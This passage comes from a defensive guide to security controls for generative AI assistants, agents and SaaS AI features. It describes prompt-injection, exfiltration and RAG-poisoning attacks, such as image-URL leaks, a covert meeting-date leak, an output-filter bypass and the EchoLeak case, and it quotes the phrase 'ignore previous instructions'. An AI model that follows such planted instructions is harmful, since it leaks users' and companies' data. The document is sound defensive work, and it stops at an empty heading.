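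NIST's overlays could reword existing controls, which their format permits, and add new ones. NIST has invited suggestions for controls that SP 800-53 does not contain. Only adding more discussion to existing controls, as nearly all of the January sample does, would not be enough. Until the generative AI and agent volumes appear, it makes sense for an organisation that already uses SP 800-53 to keep it as its main list and add AISVS requirements wherever a system could satisfy the existing control and still be open to the relevant attack.

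## Detecting malicious input and limiting what it can do

Two kinds of control defend against prompt injection. Some try to detect an attacker's instructions or make the model ignore them. Others limit what the system can do, so that an attack achieves little even when the model follows those instructions. For the email agent in the last section, a filter that scans incoming mail is the first kind, and a mail server that blocks unapproved outgoing messages is the second. Both kinds apply to all four types of AI use, though a chat assistant with no tools has few actions to limit and an agent usually has many.

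### Controls that judge text

An *instruction hierarchy* is a ranking of instruction sources that developers train a model to follow. It typically puts the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in an email or web page. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that these hierarchies reduce the risk of injection but don't remove it, and notes that researchers have tested them mostly on static models rather than deployed agents.

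An *input classifier* is a separate model, usually a small one, that scores incoming text for signs of an attack. The harness blocks anything above a chosen score. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several alternatives to blocking. A filtering model can delete suspected instructions and keep the rest of the text. The harness can also repeat the user's task after the untrusted text, or mark that text to make its source clearer to the model. These methods fit into existing products without much redesign, but they generally depend on behaviour the model has learned, so they can't guarantee protection.

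An *output filter* checks what the model produces before a person sees it or a tool acts on it. It might block a reply that contains a card number. This can catch an attack that nobody noticed in the input, but an attacker can try to get around the filter by asking the model to spell the digits out as words.

Lists of forbidden phrases are the weakest way to detect malicious input. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against blocking phrases like "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker has endless ways to reword them. It also tells buyers to beware of any product whose vendor claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

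### Controls that limit consequences

The simplest limit is a fixed permission that software outside the model enforces. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that untrusted content should never be able to authorise a consequential action by itself, and that the limits should hold even when the agent is mistaken or manipulated.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a system of this kind for coding agents. Before the agent opens any file, a model is given only the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the job will need. Ordinary code turns that prediction into a list of permissions and freezes it. Each agent on the job gets its own shorter list, so an agent that runs tests may be unable to edit source code. In 75 test runs with planted instructions, the attacker's action went ahead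 3 times, compared with 33 to 47 times under three other permission schemes. The agents completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 68 to 72 under the other schemes, which is a small drop at most, although the test covered only five Python tasks. The permissions don't keep data confidential, because an agent can still copy secrets from a file it is allowed to read into one it is allowed to write.

Permissions that only name tools can be too coarse. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a banking assistant that reads a landlord's notice and raises the user's standing order for rent to 1,200. An attacker has planted text in the notice asking the assistant to redirect the standing order for a Spotify subscription to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so permission to "update standing orders" allows both. A useful limit has to cover which order the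 assistant may change and who may receive the money.

A test can hide this weakness if every attack fails. When the model ignores the planted text, it never requests the harmful change, so the test doesn't show whether the permission would have blocked it. Sharma and colleagues therefore send unneeded requests directly to the defence and record which ones it would allow.

### CaMeL on one request

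Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published a more ambitious design, CaMeL, in 2025. It separates trusted instructions from untrusted data and sets rules for where the data may go. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains how the design builds on his earlier proposal to use two models.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send `contract.pdf` to the address in a supplier's latest email. An ordinary agent would read the email and then decide what to do next, so the email's text could change the decision. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

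1. A *privileged model* reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the email and stores it where the privileged model can't see it.
3. A *quarantined model*, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email.
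5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the recipient is trusted, it sends the file; otherwise, it asks the user.

The program would look roughly like this:

```
email    = get_latest_email(sender="supplier")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address", email)
contract = get_file("contract.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

An instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox has no effect, because the program has no line that forwards the inbox and the quarantined model cannot add one. A subtler attack causes the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of the supplier's, so the program runs as written but with the wrong recipient. Willison's original design had this flaw. CaMeL's labels fix it by marking the address as untrusted, so the interpreter pauses for confirmation.

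However, the label doesn't show whether the address is correct. The supplier's genuine address would carry the same label, so the user sees the same approval question either way unless the address is already on a trusted list. A user who approves every such question loses the protection when it is needed. Willison worries about this too, and points out that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged.

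Labels can also record who may read a piece of data, so a policy could block sending the contract to someone without access to it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the program before any of it runs. If the program would message an untrusted recipient, the check can reject it and give the privileged model feedback on what to fix.

### What CaMeL costs and where its guarantee stops

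Researchers often test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and team chat, plus planted attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's competing design completed 59.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents on a different benchmark of professional tasks. With its policies turned off, CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. This drop came only from separating the two models. Without the policies, nothing would have stopped the contract going to the wrong address. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning the policies on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. An organisation that adopts CaMeL will probably see a noticeable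 drop in completed tasks, but these results vary too much to predict its size for a particular product.

Most of the difficulty comes from planning without seeing the data. The privileged model has to know in advance what each tool will return, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add that information to the tool descriptions. A request such as "do whatever the supplier asks in this email" is even harder to plan for, because the steps are in the email, which the privileged model isn't allowed to read.

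This difficulty is greater for agents that operate a computer screen, because the planner must prepare for cookie banners, login pages and failed clicks it can't see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to such agents and keeps at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. It also shows that although a fixed program controls which actions can run, false information can still determine which of them does. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The program already includes a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site.

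The labels are also incomplete. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL labels a variable when secret data causes the program to change it, but not when secret data causes the program to leave it unchanged. An unchanged variable could therefore reveal, for example, that a bank balance is above a certain sum.

The guarantee can also fail when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applicants. A coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and put the summary into a message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read an instruction that the researchers had planted in the database and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. They fixed this by passing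 instructions and data between agents separately. With that change, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against any of the five models.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two is much coarser than CaMeL, and a designer can apply it before building anything. It allows an unsupervised agent at most two of the three properties described earlier in one session: processing untrustworthy input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating externally. Stealing data through prompt injection requires all three, because the agent has to read the attacker's text, access the data and send it out.

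The assistant that sends contracts fails if it can read all incoming mail, open the user's files and send messages to any address without the user's approval. It then has all three properties, so a stranger could email it asking for `contract.pdf` and receive the file. The assistant passes if it reads the same mail and files but the mail server only lets it save drafts, which the user sends after checking the recipient and the attachment. It can then no longer communicate externally by itself.

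Whether the drafting assistant passes depends on details that a product description may leave out. If the assistant can also delete messages or create forwarding rules, it fails because it can change something.

A designer could remove a different property instead. The assistant might read mail only from trusted senders, though a trusted colleague can still forward a stranger's message. Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. For instance, it could search the web and then open internal files, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them. The attacker's text may still be in its context, but the agent cannot send anything out.

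Meta acknowledges that some popular uses will be hard to fit within the Rule of Two, such as agents that run in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. CaMeL is more flexible because it lets an agent have all three properties and controls how data moves between them. But the Rule of Two is far easier to check, which is a considerable advantage in a baseline.

### Whether detection could ever be enough

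David C argues that detection cannot solve prompt injection the way programmers solved SQL injection, the equivalent attack on databases. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so training and marking add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't have. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends designing the system assuming that someone will confuse it. He also favours reducing a model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is processing, so that an assistant reading a stranger's email would have only the stranger's access.

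This is a strong argument against expecting a guarantee from the model. It doesn't show how often a well-trained model will fail, and a very low failure rate might be acceptable for some uses.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could be deceived. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The email may contain no suspicious instruction. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the approval is real, and a forged email can use exactly the same words as a genuine one.

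In the proof, an agent that has the same information about a forged claim as about a genuine one must pay both with the same probability, *p*. It wrongly pays a forged claim with probability *p* and wrongly refuses a genuine one with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. An agent that pays 90% of genuine claims will also pay 90% of forged ones. Reading the email more carefully cannot help, because nothing in it distinguishes a forged claim from a genuine one.

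The proof applies only where the two cases look identical to the agent, and it doesn't establish that every system has such cases. An agent that can look up the approval in the company's expenses system can tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that an attacker can invent any number of stories, while each method of verification covers only some of them. That seems right for an assistant with a very general job, but if an assistant only pays refunds, the company could plausibly verify everything that matters.

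They also tested two classifiers from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed by a single clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant had authority to reply. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart. The test was slightly unfair, since Meta built the classifiers to find more obvious attacks and they had no information about what the user had authorised. But a company that installed one to protect its email agent would have the same problem.

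### The case for relying more on the model

The main counterargument is that newer models resist planted attacks much better. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that, without CaMeL, these attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, but in none of 949 attempts against the newer GPT-5.5. They warn that the zero may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks, because adaptive attacks, which are designed around the defence, have beaten every frontier model in large-scale testing.

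Clear instructions also help. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents email threads that mixed a task the user had authorised with a request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases, but in none once the user had said that external messages needed approval. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%. The threads contained no deliberate attacks, so the results show only better judgement about ordinary requests, and an organisation also needs agents to resist malicious ones.

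Training a model to resist injection can also make it more vulnerable to some attacks. In another of their tests, the user asked only for a summary of emails, which falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. A model trained to resist injection sent a reply 88.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the model it was based on.

The other reply is that strict limits make assistants less useful. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who openly acknowledge that their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. *Environment Steering* (2026) compares nine existing defences on one model and finds that six, including CaMeL, kept attacks rare but completed few tasks. The other three completed many tasks but left the system nearly as exposed as it would be with no defence. Two of the six were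 detectors, so detection can also get in the way of useful work. The paper's own method, which restricts data flow, completed 61% of tasks with no successful attacks. That is encouraging, but it is one result on one model, reported by the method's designers.

How much a team relies on the model should depend on what happens when the model is wrong. A team can probably tolerate an occasional bad summary of its own meeting notes, but it shouldn't accept the same error rate from an agent that can send contracts to strangers, however good the latest model is. David C goes further and says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

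### Why layers help less than they seem to

Security teams often add another filter when the ones they have are imperfect. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 malicious emails through two filters that each miss 10% of attacks. The first filter lets 100 through. If the filters' failures are independent, the second misses 10 of those, so 1% of the attacks reach the model.

But the second filter's 10% miss rate is for malicious emails in general, and the 100 that reach it have already got past the first filter, so they are probably harder to detect than average. If the second filter misses half of them, 50 get through, or 5% of the original 1,000. If it misses everything the first filter misses, all 100 get through and it adds nothing. The combined miss rate is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the share of its misses that the second filter also misses. Measuring that share requires testing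 both filters on the same attacks. It could be below 10% if the filters check for very different things.

Some evidence suggests that failures overlap. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had an automated attacker refine emails until they succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, then tried the best ones unchanged on models from other companies. They worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% of the time on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The test used agents, not filters, but if two filters overlapped as much as Claude and GPT-5.4 did, about 63 of the 1,000 emails would get through instead of 10.

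Even a true 1% miss rate gives limited protection when attackers can keep trying. Willison writes that in application security, "99% is a failing grade". If each malicious email has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 300 different ones has about a 95% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

A limit is usually a better second layer than another filter, because it fails for different reasons. The mail server blocks unapproved outgoing messages regardless of how the attacker worded the email, so fooling both filters doesn't improve the attacker's chance of getting one sent. Human approval is less independent, because a forged note from the boss that convinces the model may also convince the user, particularly if the user reads only the model's summary.

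Filters are still worth having even with a firm limit in place. They reduce the number of bad requests that people have to review, and they may catch an email written to distort a summary, which no restriction on sending would prevent. They can also give early warning. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failed attempts in the logs may reveal an attack in time to respond.

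## Controls for generative AI assistants

Because a generative AI assistant changes nothing outside the conversation, most of its controls cover what information employees may put in, what retrieval may add, and who sees the result. An organisation that buys a chat service depends on the provider for many of these controls, while one that builds an assistant on another company's model has to set up most of them itself.

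One question is enough to show where each control acts. Suppose a salesperson, Priya, asks her company's assistant what regional managers earn.

### Before the question reaches the model

Priya first signs in. AWS's *Securing generative AI* distinguishes consumer use from enterprise use by whether the company has a contract with the provider. Without one, Priya is on the same terms as any member of the public, even if she pays for a subscription. A work account puts her under the company's contract, and IT staff can close it when she leaves. It also lets the assistant reliably identify her, which matters when it searches for documents.

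Another control is a rule on what employees may type into an assistant, since they might paste in confidential data such as a customer's file. A company could allow only public information in consumer chatbots but allow most internal data in a service it has a contract with. Data loss prevention software can enforce part of this rule by inspecting what people send and blocking content such as customers' personal details. AWS expects the software to work better against accidental leaks than against determined people, who can encrypt or disguise the data.

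Once the provider has the text, the company relies mainly on the contract. AWS suggests asking whether the provider uses customer data to train or improve its models, whether the customer can opt out, and which other companies receive the data. AWS's list should also include how long the provider keeps conversations, because a provider can promise not to train on a conversation and still store it for years. CIS's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer* calls for strict retention and deletion policies. Customers can't inspect the provider's servers, so AWS recommends reviewing the provider's design documents and requesting independent audit reports.

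### Why the system prompt should hold no secrets

The harness then adds the developer's standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, to Priya's question. These instructions might be to keep answers brief and never reveal salaries.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. If the prompt contains a database password, anyone who gets the model to repeat its instructions has the password. Even if the model never repeats the prompt, people can work out many of its rules from which requests the model refuses.

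The instruction about salaries is also weak because, if the figures are already in the model's context, they are protected only as long as the model follows the instruction. AWS gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that retrieves a customer's record, including an internal fraud score. Removing the score before the record goes into the prompt is safer than instructing the model not to reveal it. AWS advises designers to assume that users can see the whole prompt. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP's 2026 list of the main risks includes "hidden context exposure", a name that would cover the fraud score as well as the system prompt.

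The application also has to get the user's identity from outside the conversation. In another of AWS's examples, customer X tells a chatbot to pretend that he is customer Y and list Y's last ten orders. The attempt fails if the application attaches X's identity to every request it sends to the order system, because the order system then returns only X's orders, regardless of the model's output.

### Retrieval and the HR file

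The assistant searches the company's documents to answer Priya. Many assistants use *vector search*, which represents each passage as a list of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This finds passages with a similar meaning but doesn't check who is allowed to read them.

Suppose the HR department keeps a salary review that only its own staff can open. It is probably the most relevant file in the company for Priya's question. If the assistant searches through an account that can read everything, it will copy the figures into the prompt and give her an accurate answer. The figures leak without any attack. The assistant is a confused deputy here because it used its own access to retrieve a file that Priya isn't allowed to open.

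The remedy is to run each search with the user's own permissions. Software limits the search to documents Priya can open, so the figures never reach the model. She might get the published pay policy instead, while a colleague in HR who asks the same question gets the figures.

Ordinary code, not a language model, should decide what each user can access. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a system in which a language model enforces access by job role. In a test with invented roles, it was right 85% of the time, or wrong about once in every seven decisions, and the paper acknowledges that the system isn't ready to deploy. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, cites a test by Budigi and Sirigiri in which permission checks inside the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a drop from about two leaks to none,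 which is weak evidence on its own. The better argument for checking permissions in the database is that the model can't quote passages it never receives.

The check works only if the permissions it reads are correct and up to date. If somebody saved the salary review in a folder open to all staff, a common problem in office suites, the assistant could pass the check and still show the review to Priya. Search indexes may also hold their own copy of the permissions. If Priya moves out of HR on Monday and the index updates on Friday, she can still get answers from HR files until then.

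Permission checks at retrieval don't protect salary reviews if the company has fine-tuned the model on them, because the information is then in the model itself. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore et al., 2025) proposes giving a fine-tuned model only to people who may read every document in its training data. According to AWS, removing one record from a fine-tuned model means repeating the fine-tuning without it.

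Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft argue that limiting an assistant to the asking user's permissions does not always prevent leaks. In their example, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and includes hidden text instructing her assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds a figure of $7 million, which she is allowed to see, and suggests 7 May. The date looks ordinary to Alice, so she sends the reply, which reveals the revenue to Bob.

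The proposed control would let the assistant use only documents that both Alice and Bob can open, unless Alice agrees to an exception. That would stop this attack, but if Bob is a customer who can open almost none of the company's files, Alice would have to approve nearly everything useful. A reasonable minimum is to apply the asking user's permissions everywhere and also apply the recipient's to the most sensitive collections.

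### Poisoned collections

Permissions control who can read a document but don't ensure that it is true. *Poisoning* a retrieval collection means planting text in it so that the assistant gives an answer the attacker has chosen. The best-known attack is PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reports that five planted passages per question were enough for PoisonedRAG to succeed more than 90% of the time.

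*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tested how well defences work against PoisonedRAG's passages. Dahal and Xiong took 100 questions from each of two public datasets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with a false target answer for each question. They recorded four answers to every question, using a clean and a poisoned collection, each with and without a defence. The assistant ran on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and read the five highest-ranked passages. A second model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim.

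With one planted passage per question, the undefended assistant endorsed the false answer to 35 of the 100 HotpotQA questions. A filter called TrustRAG reduced this to 11. An instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, which a developer might assume would help, raised it to 61. On Natural Questions, the corresponding figures were 42, 7 and 55. The judge was unsure about roughly ten HotpotQA answers both with and without the filter, so those counts may be somewhat low.

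The TrustRAG filter's apparent value depended heavily on how Dahal and Xiong counted answers. When they counted every HotpotQA answer that contained the false claim's wording, the total was 60 with or without the filter. But some answers mentioned the claim only to question or reject it. In a manual check, only 6 of 20 answers that the filter seemed to have made worse actually endorsed the claim.

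A defence that works well against one planted passage can also fail against several. One detector that looked for unusual retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 bad answers when the context held one planted passage, but none when it held five.

Even the good results may overstate how well filters work. Kumar and Sahaym found that PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage, which makes the passages easier for filters to detect. When they deleted the question, 93% of the passages were still retrieved, and the share that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%.

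Newer models are still vulnerable. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) inserted planted security advice directly into the context of five models, with 15 scenarios each. The harmful instructions appeared in 7 of GPT-5.3's 15 answers, the lowest count, and in 14 of Llama 4's. Thornton counted these by matching text, so the same caution applies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 must have had at least 7 matches, since that was the lowest count, but a model judging its answers found a safety violation in only one.

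Thornton also tried combining vector search with keyword search. The attack needed the search to return two planted documents together. In a collection of security questions and answers, vector search alone returned both in 19 of 50 attacks, and the combined search never did. Attacks designed for both kinds of search succeeded 20% to 44% of the time, though in a smaller collection. In a sample of Wikipedia articles, both planted documents came up in all 25 attacks, with or without keyword search. Thornton counts those attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for harmless questions and so weren't hidden, but the planted text still reached the top results. Keyword search is worth adding where it takes few extra resources, but a baseline shouldn't depend on it.

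All these attacks require the attacker to get text into the collection. The strongest control is to let only named people and systems add documents, and to record where each document came from. This works well for HR policies but badly for support tickets, which outsiders write, so answers based on those tickets need more checking.

### Links, images, logs and costs

The chat window may turn parts of the model's text into links and images, and a browser fetches images automatically. Suppose an HR manager asks about salaries, and a planted passage tells the model to add an image from the attacker's site, with the salary figures at the end of the image's address. When the manager's browser loads the image, it sends the figures to the attacker, even if she clicks nothing. A link needs a click, but its visible text can hide where it leads.

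A chat assistant with no tools can still leak data through an image in its answer, because the image loads before a person can review it. The application should load images only from approved sites and show the real destination of each link. A developer who displays answers on a web page should also make sure the browser shows any code in them as text instead of running it. OWASP covers such failures under "improper output handling".

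*AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing company AI, recommends recording the search query, the user's identity, the permission decision and its reason, and the source documents' identifiers and versions for each retrieval. If someone later finds a planted passage, the company can use these records to trace which employees received it. CIS notes that logs, like prompts and answers, often contain sensitive information, so they need encryption, access limits and a deletion date of their own. Keeping logs longer makes investigations easier but leaves more for an intruder to steal.

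Spending limits matter most to organisations that build their own assistants, because providers usually charge for each request. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* lists financial loss and denial of service among the results of uncontrolled use. AWS recommends protecting the application against floods of requests and stopping users from calling the model directly. A company-wide cap alone would let one person use up everybody's allowance, so each user also needs a lower limit.

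### What is new in the CIS guide

CIS's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026) applies the 18 existing CIS controls to language models. Many of the safeguards are ordinary: asset inventories, secure configuration, identity, logging, vulnerability management and supplier management. CIS also names areas that need their own explicit controls, including changes to prompts and guardrails, the boundaries of the model's context, the origin of models and datasets, and the containment of systems that behave unexpectedly.

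Some of these controls extend existing security practices to AI. *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* (Sander, 2026) describes system prompts as configuration that needs the usual change control. (Sander works for Astrix, the security company that was the guide's principal author.) A one-sentence edit can change the assistant's answers to every employee, so a second person should approve it, as they would a firewall change. Checking a model's origin is much like checking downloaded software. CIS also recommends staying on a fixed model version. A company that hosts its own model can do this, but a customer of a chat service may not be able to.

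The context boundary is the most novel of them. Security boundaries normally separate networks, machines or accounts, but CIS adds one around the text a model reads and tells organisations to treat all of that text as untrusted. An assessor would struggle to test that as it stands. Sander's rule that a model's output must never authorise access is easier to check. Under that rule, nothing the model writes in response to Priya's question can open the HR file.

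### Employees' use of unapproved assistants

These controls do nothing if Priya asks a chatbot on her own phone instead.

A company has reason to block unapproved assistants because it has no contract with their providers and no record of what staff send them. A web filter can block connections to known chatbots, and software on company laptops can do the same away from the office. An auditor can test either control quickly. But AWS acknowledges that people can get around these controls by using home Wi-Fi or moving data to a personal device. Block lists also go out of date, and they don't easily cover an AI feature that a vendor adds to software the company already uses.

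The reason to offer an approved assistant is that employees who want help with work, such as summarising a long report, may well get around a block on consumer chatbots, and the company will then know less about what they are doing than it did before. An approved assistant comes with a contract, work accounts and a log. However, it costs money and can introduce a new risk. If it is badly configured, it could show the salary review to the entire staff, whereas a consumer chatbot can't read that file unless somebody uploads it.

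Both cases rest on predictions about how employees will behave. AWS explains how people can evade a block but gives no figures on how many do or whether an approved assistant reduces that number. A company can gather some evidence by counting visits to consumer chatbots from its network before and after it introduces its own. The count would miss personal phones, so an anonymous staff survey would help.

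Most companies should probably offer an approved assistant first and then block the others. A company with very sensitive data may have to block them immediately and accept that some employees will get around the block.

### A minimum set of controls

The values in the table are illustrative, and each organisation would set its own. A chat service with no connected documents doesn't need the two controls on retrieval and document sources.

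| Control | Parameter, with an example | Evidence that it is in place |
|---|---|---|
| Staff sign in with work accounts | Time until a leaver loses access: 4 hours | A test account closed that morning cannot sign in |
| Rules limit which data staff may enter | Prohibited data: customers' health records | The software blocks a dummy health record |
| The contract covers training and retention | Longest time the provider keeps conversations: 30 days | The signed clause, and the matching setting in the administrator's console |
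| Retrieval uses the asking user's permissions | Longest delay before a permission change reaches the index: 1 hour | A sales account asks about a marked HR file, and the log shows that the file never reached the model |
| Only named people and systems can add documents | The list of names, reviewed every 3 months | An ordinary account fails to add a document, and sampled documents have a recorded source |
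| The system prompt holds no secrets, and a second person approves changes | Who may approve: the application's owner | A scan finds no passwords or keys, and the live prompt matches the last approved version |
| The application restricts images and reveals link destinations | Approved image sites: the company's own | A test answer containing an outside image causes no request to that site |
| Logs connect answers to users and sources | Retention: 90 days | A reviewer traces a randomly chosen answer to the user and the document versions behind it |
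| Each user and the whole application have usage limits | 100 requests per user per hour, plus a monthly budget | The application stops a test account at request 101 |
| The company offers an approved assistant and blocks others | How often staff update the block list: monthly | A company laptop cannot open a listed chatbot, and each exception has an owner |
| Staff can disconnect a document collection or switch off the assistant | Longest time to do so: 30 minutes | The record of a timed drill |

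## Controls for AI features inside SaaS products

With a SaaS AI feature, the vendor chooses the model, writes the system prompt and decides what the feature can do. The customer can't put its own filter in front of the model or change how the software around the model handles links. It has only the settings the vendor offers, the contract, and its own decisions about which people, files and other software the feature can reach.

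Vendors often turn new features on by default. In May 2025, Google began saving staff conversations with Gemini, its AI assistant, for customers of its Workspace office suite. Administrators had from 5 May to about 22 May to choose a different setting (Google, *Pre-configure Gemini app conversation history admin settings before they take effect*, 2025). They had only six days when Google (2026) added conversation history to the Gemini panel in its office apps, with the controls available on 25 February and the feature reaching the first users from 3 March. A default may be sensible, but the vendor chooses it for all its customers without knowing what they keep in their files.

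### Dividing the work

Many AI features also depend on *connectors*, which let one product read or change data in another. A connector usually holds an *access token*, a string of characters that it presents instead of a password. Anyone who steals the token can generally use it.

The table divides the controls between vendor and customer. The values are illustrative.

| Control | Vendor's part | Customer's part | Example of a value and a check |
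|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Announces new AI features, with dates | Lists each feature, its owner and what it can read | Updated monthly; the list matches the administrator's console |
| Review before use | Offers a setting before release | Keeps the feature off until someone has reviewed it | Decision within 10 working days; a sampled feature has a recorded decision |
| File access | Applies each user's permissions | Removes sharing that is too wide | An ordinary test account cannot find a marked confidential file |
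| Prompt injection | Filters input, and restricts links and images | Excludes outsiders' content where a setting allows it | The vendor supplies attack-test results less than 6 months old |
| Connectors | Protects the tokens it holds | Approves each connector, narrows its access and replaces its token | Tokens last 30 days at most; an old token fails |
| Data location | States where it stores and processes data | Chooses a region and checks that it covers AI processing | The contract names the region and the subcontractors |
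| Training and retention | Follows the agreed terms | Buys the right licence and sets the retention period | 3 months; the console shows the same value |
| Logs | Records use of the feature and access by its own staff | Turns logging on and copies the logs elsewhere | A test query appears in the copy within 1 hour |
| Switching off | Provides a switch for each place the feature appears | Tests the switches and cancels the tokens | A test account loses the feature everywhere within 1 hour |

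### Finding and reviewing features

An inventory of AI features needs an entry for each place a feature appears, because an invoice lists only products and one product can have several AI features. In a March 2025 copy of its help page, Google warned administrators that the switch for the Gemini app had no effect on other AI features in Workspace. Gemini has since been added to the browser too. Google's *Gemini in Chrome will soon be generally available* (2025) describes an assistant that can draw on up to ten open tabs. If one of those tabs shows the payroll system, Gemini may be able to read payroll data even though nobody connected it to that system.

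A reviewer can ask the questions from the earlier table of AI types. The most important are whether the feature reads outsiders' content and what it can change. With only six days' notice, a company needs to decide in advance whether the feature stays off if nobody finishes the review. Keeping it off is safer. If the vendor provides no way to turn the feature off, the company can limit who has a licence or record that it accepts the risk.

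### Files that too many people can open

Permission checks don't protect a file that is shared too widely, such as a salary review saved in a folder open to all staff. Before AI search, such a file might have gone unnoticed for years, but an assistant can find it for anyone who asks a related question.

Few companies can check every file before they turn on an assistant, so it makes sense to start with folders open to the whole company and search them for payroll, health and legal documents. For the most sensitive files, Promevo, a reseller of Google's products, points to client-side encryption, which stops Gemini from reading them but also means nobody can use Gemini to summarise them.

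### EchoLeak: the vendor's filters fail

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. An outsider could email an employee, and when the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, the answer could leak internal data to the outsider without the employee clicking anything. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) matches the failures to controls in SP 800-53.

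| Safeguard | What went wrong | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for injected instructions | It passed an email that read like ordinary business | SI-10, SI-8, SI-4 |
| Least privilege | Copilot combined an outsider's email with internal files | AC-6 |
| Removal of outside links | It missed one way of writing a link | AC-4, SC-7, SI-4 |
| List of sites that images may load from | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch content from other sites | AC-4, SC-7, SC-7(3), SI-4 |

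The employee was allowed to open both the email and the files, so a check on the user's permissions would have passed. Having several filters also didn't help much, because the researchers could work on each one in turn until they could bypass them all.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before it became public in June, and knew of no attack on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle, which is true in that researchers demonstrated it on a widely used product.

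Customers could not have repaired the filters, but they could have cleaned up file permissions to reduce what a successful attack would reach. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft has reportedly added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts. Those options would block this route, but Copilot would also miss genuine emails from suppliers.

Customers may be unable to see such a leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. The data leaked from the service's servers, so the customer's monitoring of its browsers and laptops could have shown nothing.

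### Salesloft Drift: stolen access tokens

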